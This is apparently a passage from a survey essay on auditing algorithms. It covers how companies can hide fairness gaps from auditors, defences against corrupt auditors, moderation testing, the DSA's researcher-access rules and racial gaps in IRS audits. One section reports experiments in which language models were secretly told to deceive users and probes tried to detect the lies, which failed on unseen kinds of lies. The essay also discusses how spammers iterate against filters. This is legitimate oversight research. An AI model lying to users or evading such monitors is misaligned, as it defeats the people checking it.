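The researchers tested the method in simulations with credit card, criminal justice and hate speech data. In most settings, it roughly doubled the chance of catching a company that tried to hide half of its gap. With 50 planted questions and a model that predicts reoffending, the chance of catching a company hiding a racial gap rose from 68% to 90%. For a hate speech model whose smaller language group made up 8% of the data, the chance rose from 1.5% to just 2.8%.

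The doubling depends on the company being cautious. The safety margin in the researchers' formula was larger than the gap they tolerated, so they had the company remove its entire gap in the hidden audit but only half of it in the ordinary one. A less cautious company would change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

The method also can't stop a company from using a fairer model on the whole pool. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an auditor could instead send encrypted applications, which the company would process without reading. The company then couldn't tell which cases to treat differently, but running a large model on encrypted data is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

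### When some of the auditors are corrupt

An auditor may also lie on the company's behalf. That risk grows when several organizations share an audit, perhaps because each has only part of the data. One hospital may have mostly older patients, for instance, and another mostly younger ones. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each auditor queries the model with her own cases and shares only four numbers: how many people she tested from each of two groups, and how many in each group received a positive decision. The auditors add up these counts instead of averaging their separate estimates, because an auditor who has tested almost nobody from one group can't estimate the gap between the groups well.

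However, auditors cannot check each other's counts. In one experiment, a language model flagged as toxic 21% of online comments that mentioned Christians and 44% of those that mentioned Muslims. Twenty honest auditors measured this 23-point gap correctly. When two corrupt auditors joined them and reported invented counts, the estimated gap fell below 5 points and the model passed the audit.

Biswas and colleagues look for corrupt auditors by comparing each auditor's results with her own past results. Ignoring auditors whose results are far from everyone else's would also exclude honest auditors with unusual cases, whose data the audit needs. The audit runs for up to 150 rounds of 300 queries each. An honest auditor draws from the same collection of cases every round, so her results should vary only by chance. The corrupt auditors in the experiment kept adjusting their figures to cancel out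 the honest auditors' figures, which made their reports inconsistent from round to round.

Each new report has a weight of 1 / (1 + S)², where S is the number of standard deviations between the report and the auditor's earlier ones, capped at 8. A report three standard deviations away has a weight of 1/16.

In a second experiment, a language model guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The researchers combined 20 honest auditors with 1 to 19 corrupt ones. An unfair model passed in 97% of runs without the defense and 3% with it. Even with 19 corrupt auditors, the defense never let a model with a gap of 15 or 27 points pass, though a model with a gap of 6 points, just over the limit of 5, passed in 20% of runs.

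But a corrupt auditor could invent the same figures every round. Her reports would be perfectly consistent, so the method would soon give them almost full weight. An honest report usually differs from the auditor's past reports by a little over one standard deviation on at least one of the three measures the method checks, so it typically gets a weight of about a fifth. The corrupt auditor would therefore count for about as much as four honest ones. Biswas and colleagues respond that repeating the same figures takes away the flexibility she needs to cancel the honest results. That seems too optimistic, because she works for the company, which could tell her in advance how large a gap she has to hide.

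The method also assumes that the corrupt auditors don't coordinate, that someone has approved every participant, and that the company answers auditors as it answers its customers. It therefore addresses dishonest auditors, but not a company that recognizes honest auditors and answers them differently.

### Proving facts about a secret model

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that organizations use cryptography to show that they decide everyone's case by the same rule without publishing it.

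The first is a commitment. Before making any decisions, a lender runs its model and a secret random number through a function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the model from the string, but if the lender later changed even one number in the model, the function would no longer produce the same string.

The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman can convince a color-blind friend that two balls have different colors without telling him which is red. He holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. A lender can similarly prove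 that the model in its sealed envelope produces a particular decision on a particular application, without revealing the model.

Together, these tools could rule out the switch from f to g. The auditor would check that her answers came from the committed model, and customers would check theirs against the same commitment. If only the auditor received proofs, the lender could commit to a fair model for the audit and use another for everyone else. Customers therefore need proofs as much as the auditor does, though a consumer group could check a random sample for them.

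A proof that the lender applied its rule consistently doesn't show that the rule is fair. Later researchers have tried to prove fairness itself, and Godinot and colleagues describe three examples. A 2023 system proves that a company used a fair procedure to train a decision tree. A 2024 system lets outsiders audit a model without seeing the model or its data. A 2025 system proves fairness on the cases the model receives in actual use, because a company that chooses its own test cases could prove that its model treats those cases fairly even if it treats others unfairly. According to Godinot and colleagues, such proofs usually need the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing power.

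### Letting the company supply the test data

*P2NIA*, a scheme in which the company creates an artificial data set for the auditor, addresses a different source of error. An outsider who invents applicants may test the wrong kind of people. The researchers trained a model on census data from California to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in its predictions was 1 percentage point for Californians. An auditor who tested the model on people from another state would misjudge that gap by 13 points on average. With data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, she would wrongly conclude that the model was unfair.

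*P2NIA* avoids this error because the data come from the company's own records. To protect customers' privacy, the company can change some entries at random instead of generating artificial people. In tests on two sets of census data, the scheme usually gave much more accurate estimates than outside queries.

The setup of these tests favors *P2NIA*, however. The outside auditor chose each applicant's characteristics at random from all possible values, which could produce unrealistic combinations such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. A real auditor would use census data or past applications. The main tests also used a weak privacy setting (ε = 10), which lets one person's data change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 22,000. The estimates became less accurate with stronger privacy.

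A dishonest lender could also label its records with g, and the auditor could not tell. The scheme suits a company that wants an accurate audit but worries about its customers' privacy. A regulator who suspects cheating would do better to choose the cases herself, even if the population she tests is then slightly unrealistic.

### How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals, more queries, and more computing power. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur had earlier argued that auditors should get at least black-box access. The new experiments test when auditors need more than that.

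In each experiment, a small neural network called a probe represents the auditor. The researchers train it on examples with known answers, such as models whose fairness gap they have measured, and then test it on new ones. A larger probe represents more computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only a model's final answer. The next level adds the raw score behind the answer. Further levels add the hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations between input and output, starting with the layer closest to the output.

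The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times on three tasks. For the fairness task, they measured the average error in the estimated gap. For the two detection tasks, they measured AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Resource | Measuring a fairness gap | Detecting a switched answer | Detecting a language model's lies |
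|---|---|---|---|
| More access to internals | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | AUROC rises by 0.08 to 0.21, depending on the model |
| More queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| A larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 examples |

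For the fairness task, the researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data with five input variables, deliberately giving them fairness gaps of different sizes. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries. Internal access helped little because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a model's answers, so it can be estimated from the answers alone.

The benefit of computing power is more surprising, because an auditor can calculate the difference between two averages by hand. But with 50 people in each group, chance alone can give that difference a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. The probe can do better because it has learned from 1,155 other models what such models usually look like. A real auditor would seldom have so many similar models, so the finding that more queries help is probably more useful to her.

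The second task is the closest to audit manipulation. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small models. To simulate a lie, they answered the auditor's question with the model's response to a similar input that had produced the opposite answer. A probe that saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many queries or how much computing power it had. Access to the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the first layer helps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard, so it can reveal that the response belongs to someone else's application.

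An average of about 0.69 is still weak, though some combinations of resources did better. The test also covers only one way of cheating, in which the company uses its real model but swaps the input. If the company ran a second, fairer model on the correct input, the internals would match both the question and the answer, and the probe would have no mismatch to find. To catch that, the auditor would need planted questions or a commitment.

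For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and in some conversations they had instructions, not visible to the probe, to deceive the user. Almost all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output. With that layer and 100 example conversations, the average AUROC was 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 conversations without the layer, and with both it was 0.98. But with only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a standard that gives auditors enough access to one model may be too weak for another.

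The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new type of lie, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it otherwise gave. On these lies, the probes scored 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More training examples often made the results on new lies slightly worse, possibly because the probes had learned to recognize the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself.

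These results are stronger evidence for the authors' main conclusion than for their exact figures. The models in the first two tasks are tiny compared with commercial systems, and the charts show the best of the 64 runs, chosen using the test data, so the probes look more effective than an auditor could expect. But a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources.

Goyal and colleagues want regulators to specify access, data and computing power together, based on what the audit has to find out. They cite an investigation at OpenAI in which the outside researchers couldn't query the main model involved. A company that refuses to show its model's internals could offer an auditor more queries instead. That would often be a good trade for measuring a fairness gap but a bad one for detecting switched answers, because in the experiment no number of queries made up for seeing only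 the final answers.

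## Content moderation: test posts, vetted researchers and secret image lists

Social media companies use software to decide which posts to remove and which to recommend. Outsiders can test some of this software by submitting two posts that differ only in dialect or in the group they name. But spammers can use the same method to find wording that gets through, and nobody can legally test a filter for child sexual abuse images by sending it such images. Auditing content moderation therefore requires both direct testing and access through intermediaries.

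### Matched posts

Suppose a tester submits "My neighbors are Christian and they are lovely" and then the same sentence with "Muslim". If the software flags only the second, the name of the group changed the decision. The toxicity model in the previous section flagged comments mentioning Muslims about twice as often as those mentioning Christians, but the comments also differed in other ways that could explain the gap, which a matched pair rules out.

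Dialect is harder to isolate because a tester has to rewrite a post in, say, African American English without changing its meaning or tone, and should have speakers of the dialect check the result. Maarten Sap and colleagues compared real tweets instead in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Their models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

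Many websites buy moderation software from companies such as Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Anyone with an account can send these services text and read the scores they return, so auditors can test them without showing hateful posts to the public. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), David Hartmann and colleagues analyzed about five million queries to five services. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and posts that argued against hate, but missed hateful posts written in coded language, especially about LGBTQ people.

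*HateCheck* (Paul Röttger and colleagues, 2021) gives separate error rates for two commercial services. It consists of 3,728 short test posts, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not:

| Service | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | 10.5% | 51.8% |
| Two Hat's SiftNinja | 91.0% | 13.4% |

These rates don't predict how often either service makes mistakes on ordinary posts, because the researchers wrote the test posts to be difficult. Many of the harmless ones quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The results also depend on the cutoff. The researchers counted a post as flagged if Perspective scored it 50% or more, and a website with a higher cutoff would flag fewer harmless posts but miss more hateful ones. Both services may also have changed in the past five years.

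As with hiring software, a test of the general product doesn't show how a particular customer uses it. A platform can choose its own cutoff, consider the author's history and send borderline posts to a person. A tester could post matched texts on the platform itself, but other users' reports might affect the result, and real people would read the posts.

### Simulated accounts on TikTok

A recommendation feed depends on what the user has watched before, so researchers can't check it with a single post. Instead, they create simulated accounts, also called sock puppets. A program signs up as an invented user, watches videos and records what the platform recommends.

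Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used such accounts to check whether platforms followed the rule in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) against showing minors ads based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests. They created pairs of accounts, one with a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same sex, a German internet address and one interest (beauty, fitness or gaming).

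On the first day, each account searched for videos about its interest and watched, liked and saved them. It then spent an hour a day on TikTok's main feed for ten days in December 2025. A language model classified each video by whether its description matched the interest. The account watched matching videos to the end and skipped the rest. The two accounts in each pair ran at the same time, so a trend or a new advertising campaign would affect both.

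The totals for the three pairs were:

| | Minors' accounts | Adults' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos shown | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Ads bought through TikTok | 28 (1.2%) | 515 (11.0%) |
| Other promotional videos | 237 (9.9%) | 566 (12.0%) |

The last row covers videos in which influencers or brands promote products without paying TikTok to distribute them. The DSA's definition of an advertisement covers only content that the platform is paid to promote, so the ban on profiling doesn't apply to these videos. Of the 237 shown to minors, 217 (92%) matched the account's interest. Beauty videos made up 92% of the promotional videos shown to the girl interested in beauty, but only 6% of those shown to the other two minors. Creators had labeled 14 of the 237 as promotional.

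Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban but that minors still see highly personalized advertising. The evidence for the second finding is much stronger, because TikTok showed the minors so few formal ads that the audit could hardly have detected profiling in them. Three of the seven formal ads shown to the gaming account were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. The researchers found this difference statistically significant, but the test they used is unreliable for such small numbers. According to an exact test, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time.

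The audit also doesn't compare promotional videos with ordinary ones. If 90% of all the videos in the girl's feed were about beauty, the promotional videos would only have matched the rest of the feed. She would have seen the same advertising, but switching off ad targeting for her wouldn't be enough to change it. TikTok would have to recognize promotional videos and recommend them differently from other videos about beauty.

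The results are also less certain than the number of videos suggests, because each combination of age and interest had only one account, and a few early recommendations can shape everything an account sees later. The researchers had to drop a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because their software poorly classified the AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics that filled the pair's feeds. Using several accounts per combination would show how much feeds vary by chance, but it would cost more.

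As outsiders, the researchers couldn't see whether a creator had been paid, so they used a second AI model to classify this from three frames of each video. Its classifications matched those of human checkers about nine times in ten. The researchers also couldn't tell what age TikTok had assigned to an account, since they had supplied only a date of birth.

Simulated accounts usually violate a platform's terms of service. Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits researchers to use them when studying systemic risks, such as harm to minors or elections. The provision requires platforms to give researchers access to public data, but it doesn't mention simulated accounts, so the legal protection is less certain than Solarova and colleagues suggest.

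### What X's published code leaves out

A test with simulated accounts can show that a feed favors certain posts, but not which part of the system is responsible. Reading the code might reveal that, but researchers rarely get the chance. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code. They examined the recommendation code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023 and updated in September 2025.

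The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish, so the researchers started with the code that assembles a user's timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They ignored code that nothing in the current system calls. At 13 points they could trace no further because the running code depends on a model, list or setting that X hasn't released.

Consider a reply written by a paying subscriber and shown to someone who doesn't follow him. The code first checks that the reply is less than 48 hours old. An unreleased model then predicts the probability of 15 reactions, such as a like or a repost. The code combines the predictions into a score:

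score = 0.75 × 0.75 × Σ (weight × predicted probability)

One factor of 0.75 applies because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and the other because the post is a reply. Together they reduce the score to 56% of what it would otherwise be, but X can override these default values. The default for every weight is zero, which would give every post a score of zero, so the real weights must come from somewhere else. The code therefore shows that X predicts likes and reposts, but not which of them raises a post's score.

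The 2023 code multiplied the scores of a paying subscriber's posts by four for followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies these boosts, but the unreleased model still takes subscription status as an input. To find out how it affects scores, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score matched posts with subscription status switched on and off, a counterfactual test that only X could run.

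Moderation has also become harder to inspect. X's language model, Grok, can label posts as spam, violent or low quality, and four filters can remove posts based on such labels. The code contains the filters but not the definition of "spam" or the instructions given to Grok. Even with those instructions, an auditor would need the labels X had stored, because running Grok again might produce different ones.

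The release may also differ from the software X uses, and outsiders can't check whether it does. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the public version has had only two substantial updates. In January 2026 X separately published a rewritten version, which the audit doesn't cover.

### What spammers could learn

Bekavac and Mayer accept that publishing all of a platform's moderation rules and thresholds would help coordinated groups evade them. Learning that a filter penalizes a dialect wouldn't help these groups much, but a spammer can use a test to find a version of a fraudulent message that the filter misses.

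A scammer needs only one wording that gets past the spam filter, which he can then send to a million people. If each rewording has a 5% chance of getting through, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one that works (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Spam filters that rely on wording meet all four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for harmful gaming: wording is a weak proxy for fraud, it is easy to change, scammers profit from changing it, and the new message is just as fraudulent.

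Hate speech falls in between. A harasser could use a test to find coded insults that the filter misses. But the target still has to understand the insult, which limits how much the harasser can change it.

Stewart suggests making users wait 48 to 72 hours before they contest real-time moderation. With a 72-hour wait, a spammer who needs each answer before choosing his next attempt would take 150 days to complete 50 rounds. But if he could submit 50 versions at once, he would have all the answers in three days. A delay therefore works only if the platform allows few queries and changes its filter in the meantime.

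Platforms don't always adapt that quickly. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission describes scammers who repeatedly use the same tactics, such as fake videos of public figures recommending investments. It found that the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. A three-day delay would do little to protect a filter that scammers can get past with the same tactic for years.

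Spammers can also test a filter by posting a message and checking from a second account whether it stays up. They risk losing the first account, but the Commission says Meta failed to detect fake accounts created to post large numbers of scam ads. An official test interface would help spammers mainly if it let them test messages without risking their accounts.

The delay can make an appeal useless to honest users, for example when a post announcing tomorrow's protest is restored in three days. A platform could instead let a user immediately test a few altered copies of her own removed post, and tell her only whether each would stay up. Under US law, Section 230 would still make it hard for her to sue over the result. Vetted researchers could run larger tests for bias and publish error rates without the wordings that got past moderation.

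### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of these services in August 2026.

The first route covers public data, meaning what people can see on the platform itself, such as posts and like counts. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, apply directly to the company, which decides on the application first. They don't need a regulator's approval.

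The second covers data that the public can't see, such as which posts users reported. Here the researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. The researcher must:

- belong to a research organization
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the work
- be able to keep the data secure
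- show that she needs the data, for the period requested
- study systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them
- publish the results free of charge

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, decides most applications because most of the large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland. A researcher in another country can apply through her own regulator, but it only gives an initial opinion.

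If the coordinator in the country where the platform is based approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" (Coimisiún na Meán, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). The researcher therefore doesn't have to persuade the company herself.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. For example, if researchers ask for every post a spam filter removed and the rule that caught each one, the platform could object to releasing the rules and offer broad categories instead. The coordinator decides whether the alternative is good enough.

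The coordinator also decides how researchers may use the data. For sensitive data, it can require them to run their analysis in a secure environment without taking copies away. The platform can suggest conditions in its public catalog of available data, but under the EU's implementing rules, published on EUR-Lex, these suggestions don't bind the coordinator. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the Irish regulator can end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

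This design protects against evasion better than against audit manipulation, because the platform prepares the data itself. Researchers could check the data against what the platform shows to simulated accounts, much as a financial auditor compares a company's books with its bank statements.

### Forty-nine applications

The system for non-public data opened in late October 2025. By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on topics such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that none had been approved by mid-September, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

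In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first rejections. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over the same election. The team applied on the day the portal opened and received the Irish regulator's rejection on February 19, 2026.

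The application failed on five of the seven conditions. The team hadn't proved that its members worked at universities, because they had submitted documents in a language that wasn't official in Ireland. They also hadn't sufficiently justified the data and periods they requested, or shown that they could keep the data secure. They had followed the standards of their successful grant applications, and two of them had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40.

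Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator. They applied before the regulator published its guidance, and they now see the application as a legal procedure that a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer should help prepare. That is good advice for a large university, but small institutions may not have such staff. If only well-funded universities can prepare a successful application, they will largely determine which risks are studied.

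They also warn that researchers may be unable to share the data with the reviewers of their papers. Other scientists could then check the published results only by applying for access themselves. By contrast, another team could repeat the TikTok audit with new simulated accounts.

### Public data and the fine against X

Enforcement has so far concerned public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three violations, according to Bekavac and Mayer. One was its treatment of researchers seeking data. The other two concerned its database of ads and its blue checkmark, which anyone can buy although it suggests that X has verified the account.

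In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. It suspected both of using burdensome procedures, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*. Meta denied violating the law.

Both companies have since settled other parts of their cases. TikTok made binding commitments about advertising transparency, but Matheson's *EU Commission finds platforms addictive design breaches DSA* lists the finding on researchers' access separately. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission accepted commitments from Meta to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, but its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* doesn't mention access for researchers.

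Platforms also differ in how often they approve applications for public data. In notes from another conference, Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. These rates don't show how useful the data were. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete", and their rejected application included a request for public posts they couldn't obtain through it.

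If a platform turns a researcher away, the researcher may have to wait for the Commission to act. Peers notes that the EU's courts haven't yet settled whether individuals can sue large platforms for violating the DSA.

### What counts as data

The DSA does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by taking the word to mean ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. Many researchers in the humanities and social sciences work with texts, images and documents instead.

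Goanta and Iamnitchi asked TikTok for its internal guidelines on enforcing its rules. Under a narrow reading of "data", a manual for moderators doesn't count, although a researcher would need it to tell whether a moderator had made a mistake or followed a bad rule. The DSA doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that nothing in Article 40 excludes it. Many of the pieces missing from X's release are settings and stored labels, which count as data even under a fairly narrow definition.

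The implementing rules support a broader reading, because their examples of what researchers may request include the results of experiments on users and information about moderation systems. Researchers still have to guess what data a company holds. Data catalogs are supposed to tell them, but Weller described the catalogs as superficial, according to Bruns.

Platforms have also argued that their data are too sensitive to entrust to researchers. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data. That reply exposes an inconsistency, but it doesn't apply equally to all data. A record of which posts a person read about an illness is more sensitive than the public posts a marketing company might buy.

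EU guidelines on how the DSA fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could have clarified how platforms should share such records, but they have no section on researchers' access. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on September 17, 2026. The guidelines have sections on advertising, recommendations and minors. The only "Article 40" in the table of contents is the GDPR's, on codes of conduct.

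The board says recommending particular content may sometimes count as an automated "decision" under the GDPR, especially if it can have serious consequences for someone. A user affected by such a decision could then have a stronger claim to an explanation, like the one the EU's Court of Justice required in the credit case.

### Researchers in Britain

British researchers can apply under Article 40 without being based in the EU, as long as they study risks there. A taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded data program, spent a year gathering evidence from researchers, regulators and civil society groups. In September 2026 it concluded that researchers still face major barriers to studying subjects such as children's wellbeing and misinformation (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

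Boutopoulou (2026), lead author of the taskforce's report, explains in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that access has become worse. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts. Meta has agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps in the United States, subject to a court's approval, and the British government expects similar protections. Boutopoulou argues that without data, nobody outside the company can establish whether such limits work.

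The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets British ministers make regulations that require platforms to give researchers information. Europe's first year suggests that those regulations should specify what evidence applicants need and which documents and records count as data.

### Lists of illegal images

Even access limited to vetted researchers is too open for the systems that detect known images of child sexual abuse. Companies find these images by comparing users' files with a list of fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from an image and designed to stay nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the file. Organizations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain compile the lists.

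Outsiders can't test such a system with real examples, because possessing them is a crime. The organizations can't publish the fingerprints either, since offenders could check which of their images the police already know about. But a secret list requires a great deal of trust, because users would have no way to find out if a government pressured a company to add a political cartoon or a photograph of a protest.

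Apple faced this objection in August 2021, when it announced a plan to check photos on people's phones before they were uploaded to its iCloud service. It intended to use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organizations in different countries. Critics replied that users would have to take Apple's word for that, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer designed three ways for the public to check an image-matching system without seeing its secret list. Their designs build on existing cryptographic methods that compare a user's image with the list without showing the list to the user or unmatched images to the company.

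The first is certification, in which outside groups examine the list and approve it with digital signatures that users' devices can check. If the company later added an image without the groups' approval, the signatures would no longer match the list. This works best when the groups are independent of one another and answer to different governments.

The company can also prove that a particular lawful image, such as a famous photograph of a protest, is not on the list. Anyone could check the proof without learning what the list contains. This is a limited use of the zero-knowledge idea from the previous section. The company can't offer such proofs for whatever images users choose, because an offender could then find out which of his images are on the list.

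The third check ensures that users eventually find out if the system wrongly matches one of their images and thereby reveals it to the company. Even if only one harmless image in a million matched by accident, a service that checked two billion images a day would produce about 2,000 false matches daily. Delaying the notice would leave time to investigate genuine matches. A delay also makes more sense here than in an appeal over a removed post, because the notice is still useful a month later.

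These checks can't establish that everything on the list is illegal. Users still have to trust the groups that approved the list, and a proof about one photograph doesn't cover any others. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't resolve the objections to scanning private files. But their design would make it much harder for a company to change the list secretly, which was one of the main fears about Apple's plan.

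### Authorized testers of image models

Fingerprints can identify only images that someone has already found, so they don't help with new images made by AI. The Internet Watch Foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. A developer would like to know before release whether its image model can produce such material, but a tester who produced it would commit a crime under British law.

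In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to try to make a model produce illegal images, under conditions meant to keep the material secure and protect the testers. The proposal also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

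Under the proposed amendment, testing could begin only after ministers designated the testers and set the conditions. The amendment would give the testers permission but wouldn't require developers to give them access. An authorized charity could test a model that anyone can download, but it would need a company's cooperation to test one kept on the company's own servers.

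## Tax audits and welfare fraud: checking systems whose rules are kept secret

Tax and benefit agencies use scoring rules to decide whom to investigate, and they usually keep the rules secret. Outsiders can't legally test them by filing invented tax returns or benefit claims. They rely instead on records that an agency or its overseer chose to share, or that journalists and campaigners obtained under public-records laws. The best-studied case is how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects taxpayers for tax audits, in which the agency itself examines a return.

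### Why Congress protected the rules

The IRS examines samples of taxpayers to measure how well people comply with the law. It used the results to build a formula, the DIF score, that picks out returns on which an audit would probably change the tax owed. Susan and Philip Long requested the survey data under the Freedom of Information Act and got a favorable ruling on appeal in 1979. Congress changed the law in 1981. In *Long v. U.S. I.R.S* (1984), the Ninth Circuit concluded from the legislative history that Congress was targeting the Longs' two cases.

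Under *Internal Revenue Code § 6103*, no law requires the IRS to disclose the standards it uses or will use to select returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. In an email published in Tax Notes as *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), an IRS lawyer advised that this provision allows the agency to withhold a taxpayer's DIF score, which is used to flag returns for audit, even during discovery.

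Publishing some rules would help people cheat. Suppose taxpayers knew that the IRS flagged every sole proprietor whose expenses exceeded 60% of receipts. A consultant with $100,000 in receipts and $20,000 in real expenses could invent another $39,000 in expenses and stay under the limit. At a tax rate of 30%, he would save $11,700. An honest shopkeeper with expenses of 65% might give up real deductions to avoid an audit.

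The consultant can't easily find the limit by trial and error. He files once a year, and the IRS audited only 0.54% of returns for 2014, so he learns almost nothing from escaping an audit. A test interface that returned scores would remove this protection.

### How the researchers measured the racial gap

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analyzed about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The team combined academics with economists from the Treasury and the IRS. According to Stanford HAI (2023), racial disparities in audits had been difficult to study because tax returns and the process for selecting audits were confidential. That changed in 2021, when President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programs affected racial equity, and Treasury economists began working with the Stanford researchers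 on anonymized data.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that a person belonged to each racial group, as Upstart's monitor had, but also used first names. Weighting people by these probabilities can understate a racial gap, so they also calculated a second estimate that tends to overstate it.

Suppose half of all taxpayers have a 20% probability of being Black and an audit rate of 1%, while the other half have a 60% probability and a 2% audit rate. Weighting by probability gives audit rates of 1.75% for Black taxpayers and 1.33% for others, a gap of 0.42 percentage points. The second method draws a straight line through the two groups and extends it to probabilities of 0% and 100%. It gives rates of 0.5% and 3%, a gap of 2.5 points. In general, with very large samples:

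weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

straight-line gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Y is 1 if the IRS audited the taxpayer and 0 otherwise, B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black and 0 otherwise, and b is the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. The true gap lies between the two estimates if both covariance terms are positive. They are positive if, on average, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability, and audits people with higher estimated probabilities more often than others of the same race. The researchers confirmed both conditions with about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which list race.

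The IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, according to the weighted estimate, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Under the straight-line estimate, the gap was 1.34 points. The two estimates imply that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers.

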